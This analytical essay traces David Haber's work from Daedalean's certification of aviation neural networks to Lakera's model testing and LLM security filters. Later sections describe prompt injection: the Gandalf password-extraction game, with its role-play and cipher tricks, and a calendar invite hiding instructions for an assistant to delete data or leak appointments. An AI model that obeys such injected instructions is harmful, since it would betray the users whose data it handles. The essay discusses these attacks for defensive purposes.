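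Daedalean had already responded to this kind of objection. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Pushing the Envelope* (2022), the company said it had developed mathematical and statistical tools for measuring a network's properties, and that these measurements could justify relying on the network under stated conditions. On this view, the network's ability to generalise matters most, whether or not anyone can explain its individual answers.

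Daedalean has the better argument about how often a system will fail. An engineer can learn from a good test how often a network misplaces the runway's corners, but not from a heat map showing that the network used the runway in the image. And if the association requires that someone be able to follow the network's internal processing step by step, no large network would qualify, however reliable it was.

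But measurement covers only the conditions that the developers thought to sample, a weakness that explanation can help with. The network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them would pass any test in which all the wolves stood in snow, but a heat map could reveal the mistake. An average error rate also does little to help someone investigate a particular accident, so the association is right to insist on records.

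EASA's guidance falls between the two. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it calls for explanations suited to the engineers or pilots who will use them, and for recorded data that investigators can examine. It also calls for additional safety measures where the network cannot be fully understood. This seems a sensible compromise, though it leaves open how much extra protection makes up for a given lack of understanding.

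### What became of Daedalean's products

Daedalean's best chance to take the method to an approved product was PilotEye, a traffic detector for small aircraft developed with the US avionics manufacturer Avidyne. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the company expected certification by the end of 2024 or early in 2025, which would have made PilotEye the first certified cockpit avionics to use machine learning. Dubois suggested in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that a system warning of runway overruns might be certified first, followed by traffic detection.

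It is unclear whether PilotEye ever received a certificate. The drone maker Destinus bought Daedalean, completing the purchase around the turn of 2026.

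## Haber's argument at Lakera for testing AI like other safety-critical systems, 2021 to 2026

Haber founded Lakera in 2021 with Matthias Kraft and Mateo Rojas-Carulla. In the career profile copied by Stackforce, he writes that Daedalean taught him how hard it is to make AI safe, and that this led to Lakera. The company first sold software for testing computer vision, then turned in 2023 to protecting language models from attack. Haber has defended both by comparing them with aviation, but the comparison fits the computer vision testing much better.

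### The argument in Haber's words

Haber gave his fullest account in a 2023 Snyk podcast interview, *AI Safety, Security, And Play With David Haber*. He defined safety as making sure that a system "behaves or functions correctly and as expected within its operating conditions." Aircraft may fly only at the altitudes they were tested for, and doctors may use a medical device only on the groups of patients it was tested for. A developer who sets narrow limits can gather convincing evidence that the system is safe within them. "I don't even say anything about the rest of the universe," Haber said. He also wanted developers to begin by writing down what they expect the system to do with different inputs, as regulated industries do in long lists of requirements.

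He then asked how to get from a network that is 96 or 97 percent accurate to a failure rate of one in a billion. The first figure is per image and the second is per flight hour, so at ten images a second the gap is about a trillionfold. Better training will not close that gap. Haber proposed designing the whole system around the network's weaknesses and protecting it while it operates.

The argument also depends on treating safety and security as nearly the same problem. For Haber, safety mostly means building a system that suits its intended use, and security means keeping it that way when outsiders try to interfere. He expected the distinction to fade as AI matures. This is a reasonable way to think about goals, but the two require different evidence, because aviation's failure rates describe accidental faults, not faults that an attacker seeks out and triggers on purpose.

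Lakera (2023) published a shorter version in its launch announcement that October. Haber said high security standards become part of everything developers do when building AI for aircraft and healthcare, and that "we need these same high standards applied in the enterprise." In a statement on the Lakera website, he adds finance to the list and asks for such standards at every step of development and operation. He doesn't name a standard in either statement or say who would check that a company had met it.

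The aviation credentials have also been exaggerated over time. In Pulse 2.0's *Lakera*, an interview from about the same time, Haber said that he and Kraft had spent the last decade building autonomous flight systems, but Daedalean was then only seven years old. A biography accompanying Swisspreneur's *Why Fortune 500 Companies Are Partnering Up with Lakera AI* (2025) credits Lakera's team with deploying AI that cannot fail "at the scale of a billion flight hours." When Haber was at Daedalean, the company was working towards that figure but had not demonstrated it.

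### Testing before release

Lakera's first product, MLTest, looked for faults in computer vision systems during development. The company explained its method in a series of articles. Most were unsigned and some were by Haber's co-founders, so they are evidence of the company's approach rather than of what Haber himself said.

In one unsigned article, which does not mention aviation, Lakera complains that computer vision teams "ship to test". They measure average accuracy on a carefully chosen dataset, release the product, and discover only in use that it misses pedestrians at night. Lakera wants them to "test to ship" instead, requiring a model to pass a set of tests before release. It takes this approach from ordinary software engineering, where developers do not merge new code until it passes its tests.

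Lakera's summary of the series lists three steps. The team first states the operational domain, using a definition from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. It then stress-tests the model inside and outside that domain. Finally, it keeps regression sets, collections of images that every new version must handle correctly. Some contain images an earlier version got wrong, and others cover situations where a mistake would matter most.

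The stress tests use fuzzing, a technique from conventional software testing that feeds a program random or altered inputs until it fails. Lakera explains that changing pixels at random is inefficient because most of the resulting images are meaningless. A vision model may also fail without crashing or raising an alarm, for example by labeling a dog as a cat. Testers therefore start from real images and alter them in realistic ways, such as adding fog of a chosen density or glare at a chosen position. A company building a robot to survey wind farms may have photographs of turbines in sunshine and of other things in rain, but few of turbines in rain. Fuzzing can produce the missing combination. When an input falls outside the operational domain, such as noise from a broken camera, the model should fail gracefully.

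The tester still needs to know the right answer for each altered image, and paying experts to label thousands of them would cost too much. Metamorphic relations solve this problem by specifying how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Lakera gives the example of a function that squares a number, which must return the same result for −3 as for 3. A tester can check this without knowing that the answer is 9.

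The same idea works for Daedalean's runway detector. Let f(x) be the corner positions that the network predicts for an image x, and let x′ be the same image with every brightness value multiplied by 0.6. The runway has not moved, so each corner should stay where it was, within a tolerance of, say, five pixels:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ 5

Suppose the network places the near left corner at column 412, row 630 of the original image. In the darkened copy, it places the corner at column 413, row 630, one pixel away, and passes. When the tester multiplies the brightness by 0.3 instead, the network places the corner at column 455, row 618, about 45 pixels from the original position, and fails. Repeating this over many images and brightness levels shows how dark a scene can get before the network becomes unreliable. In an article for Lakera, Rojas-Carulla describes a similar test with missing pixels and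 puts a model in a higher risk zone once more than 20 percent of its predictions become unstable.

Other alterations need different rules. If the tester flips an image 1,000 pixels wide from left to right, with columns numbered 0 to 999, a corner at column 412 should appear at column 587.

Developers often darken or rotate images during training and assume that this makes the model robust. Lakera found that some leading object detectors failed on the same kinds of alteration they had been trained on. In *Why ML testing is crucial for reliable computer vision*, Kraft (2023) says it is a common mistake to believe that a few such alterations will fix every robustness problem. He also admits that relying on one or two average scores had made him too optimistic about his own models.

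A metamorphic test checks consistency, which is weaker than correctness. If the true corner is at column 500, the network above passes the first test even though both of its outputs are almost 90 pixels off. The rule also holds only within a range that the operational domain has to define, because a completely black image shows no runway and the network should report none. Real dusk also differs from a dimmed photograph because it brings long shadows, camera noise and runway lights. A hundred darkened copies of one photograph still show one runway on one day, so they add almost nothing to the independent sample that the 2020 report's error bound requires. The method is therefore poor at measuring how often faults will occur in service, though it is good at finding them.

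### What Lakera kept from aviation and what it dropped

Most of Lakera's practices have a close relative in aircraft certification.

| Lakera's practice | Counterpart in aviation | What Lakera left out |
|---|---|---|
| Stating an operational domain | Operating limits and the operational domain in learning assurance | An authority that approves the limits and enforces them |
| Fuzzing and metamorphic tests | Robustness tests during verification | A required amount of testing that rises with the possible harm |
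| Regression sets | Repeating verification after a change | Formal approval of the changed system |
| Test-to-ship | Certification before entry into service | An independent decision on whether the evidence is good enough |

The most important difference from aviation is the lack of a regulator. "Ultimately, we as developers carry the burden of proof," Rojas-Carulla writes. Aircraft developers carry it too, but they have to convince a regulator that does not profit from the sale. A team using MLTest chose its own tests and pass mark, and could release a model that failed.

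Lakera also left out the numerical failure target, and so lost aviation's link between the severity of a failure and the evidence required. Lakera's three steps don't require more testing for a pedestrian detector than for a camera that counts tins on a shelf. The omission is sensible for the camera, because few companies could afford aircraft-grade evidence and few products need it. But a method meant for "mission-critical" systems needs some rule for deciding how much testing is enough.

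Neither omission seems to have been a matter of principle. In medicine, where regulators already review products, Lakera joined a committee on test datasets for pathology and advertised MLTest as a way to speed up approval. Haber has also supported regulation. In *Why We Need Concrete Use Cases for Successful AI Regulation*, he criticises both those who think governments already regulate AI far too much and those who wanted new rules immediately. In *I advised the EU on its landmark AI Act*, Haber (2024) writes that discussions of the Act had mostly concerned narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis and credit scoring, until language models nearly derailed it. Legislators then dealt with generative AI in what he calls a comparatively small addendum, and left much of the technical detail for later. He expected regulators and industry bodies to supply that detail sector by sector, roughly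 as they do in aviation.

### From testing to filtering

Lakera faced a different problem with language models, which take both the developer's instructions and the user's messages in plain English. A user can therefore slip in instructions that override the developer's, an attack called prompt injection. Lakera demonstrated it with Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a password it has been instructed to keep secret. They succeed with role play, ciphers and other tricks. At the time of the podcast, more than half a million people had made over 25 million attempts.

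Haber considered indirect prompt injection more dangerous. An attacker might send someone a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the person's AI assistant reads the invitation, it could delete the calendar or send details of other appointments to the attacker, and the person might not notice.

Lakera's answer was Lakera Guard, a filter that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. Haber told Goldman (2024), in *Lakera snags $20 million*, that customers could also specify what an application may do, for instance by forbidding a chatbot to discuss competitors. Guard resembles the runtime monitor in an aircraft, but EASA wanted monitoring as protection in case learning assurance fell short, whereas Haber came to put the monitor first. In Citi Ventures' *Securing Gen AI*, a 2025 interview with one of Lakera's investors, he called red teaming (attacking a system to find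 its weaknesses) critical before deployment, but said that "real protection" comes from enforcing the findings while the system runs.

The cybersecurity company Check Point bought Lakera in October 2025, and Haber became Check Point's vice-president for AI security. Ynet's *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* gives the price as $300 million. In CIO&Leader's *Check Point Launches AI Defense Plane to Secure the Agentic Enterprise*, Haber says organisations need more than model safety and calls for "runtime control over how AI behaves."

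Lakera's advertised performance shows how far this is from aviation's standard of evidence. According to ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle*, the product detects more than 98 percent of attacks and raises false alarms on fewer than 0.5 percent of harmless inputs. That is useful in a commercial filter, but if each attack has an independent 2 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 35 times has a slightly better than even chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure will probably need fewer attempts.

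### How well aviation practice transfers

Some of aviation's safety practices suit any AI system. Any developer can write down what a system should do, decide before testing which results would block its release, and watch for failures after release. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for a new engineering discipline that joins machine learning and safety engineering, in which machine learning researchers consider whole systems and safety engineers account for how learned components differ from conventional ones. The committee adds that manufacturers should show that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, rather than leave regulators to investigate after accidents.

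Release gates can also work for the largest models. According to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. But the standards and tests were internal, and OpenAI made the decision itself, so the case supports Lakera's test-to-ship rule more than it supports the comparison with aircraft certification.

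The National Academies committee is much less hopeful about proving that general-purpose models are safe. It says existing verification methods cannot scale up to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large models on which developers build many applications. It also says language models are not yet ready for safety-critical use. EASA likewise left generative models out of its 2025 proposal.

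A general-purpose model's operational domain has no clear boundary. A runway detector has one task and a list of conditions in which to perform it, but people use a general-purpose model to write code, discuss an illness or plan a holiday, and no list covers everything they might ask. Guy Podjarny raised a version of this objection when he interviewed Haber for the Snyk podcast. He said that an attacker can enter anything, and that the model's correct behaviour is almost as open-ended as its incorrect behaviour.

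Haber replied that developers should set limits for each application rather than for the model. They can work out which inputs a particular product should expect and guard its inputs and outputs accordingly. What counts as a mistake also depends on the product, since some products are meant to make up stories. This is a good answer for a chatbot that handles parcel deliveries, but a weaker one for an assistant that customers buy because it will attempt almost anything. Even the parcel company can only choose which questions its chatbot should answer, and its filter still has to recognise all the others. The National Academies committee warns that it is nearly impossible to develop meaningful safety metrics for a model when the system cannot detect that it has left its intended domain.

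Haber also said that he did not count on model providers to fix these problems, because the right behaviour depends so much on the application. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion. If providers could make their models safe for every use, few companies would need Lakera Guard, just as few would have needed MLTest if ordinary accuracy scores had been enough. His friendliest interviewers also had a stake, since Citi Ventures and the founders of Snyk, including Podjarny, had invested in Lakera. These interests do not make the argument wrong, and the committee, which had no such product to sell, also notes that safety engineers routinely add safeguards to make up for weak components. But it cautions that such safeguards may not fully deal with the ways learned models degrade.

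**Attackers choose their inputs.** The 2020 report's error bound limits only the average error on inputs like those in the test set, but an attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose a chatbot reveals confidential data in response to one prompt in ten million. A test with a million ordinary prompts would probably miss the fault, and ordinary customers would rarely trigger it. An attacker who finds such a prompt can reuse it and publish it. A second safeguard also helps less against attackers than against accidents. Engineers can multiply two small failure rates if the failures are independent, but an attacker searches for an input that defeats both safeguards at once.

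Haber told Podjarny that no person or company could "solve AI security", and proposed collecting as many attacks as possible and training defences on them. The attempts on Gandalf fell into about ten categories, with almost endless variations. Familiar attacks reached newly launched systems within minutes, so a filter that stops only those is still useful, though it offers much less assurance against new methods.

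The aviation industry also learns from past failures, but does so collectively. Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, argues that AI companies should share safety data as commercial airlines do. Lakera pooled attacks from players around the world but kept the resulting database proprietary and built its product on it.

Haber also proposed a better defense, which is to limit what a successful attack can achieve. For example, if a company trains a chatbot for staff questions on everyone's salary, a clever prompt may extract any of them. If conventional software instead fetches only the records that the person asking is entitled to see, no prompt can make the model reveal a salary it never received. Engineers can test that access check in the ordinary way. Daedalean used the same principle when it confined its networks to finding the runway and left the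 position calculation to conventional code. This defense makes assistants less useful, because reading email, moving money and editing files require the very permissions that make an attack dangerous.

An aircraft developer freezes a model's weights and has to repeat much of the testing after retraining, but a company using someone else's language model may get a new version every few months. In the Citi interview, Haber addressed this by defining security as a policy that an outside layer enforces on whichever model the company uses.

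The policy can stay the same when the model changes, but the evidence that it works may no longer apply. A new model might follow an instruction that its predecessor ignored, or reveal a secret in a form that the filter does not detect. Lakera's older idea of regression sets deals with this problem better. A company can rerun all its known attacks and essential tasks on every new version, at little cost, and refuse to switch if the results get worse. The National Academies committee similarly expects existing rules on retesting and recertifying changed systems to expand to cover model updates.

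Lakera's filter, Guard, also changes. Lakera told customers that its attack database grew by more than 100,000 entries a day and that this made Guard stronger. EASA considered learning during operation incompatible with current certification, and a safety engineer would want to know whether each update had broken something that used to work. But a filter left unchanged for years, as an aircraft component is, would soon be useless against attackers who keep inventing new methods.
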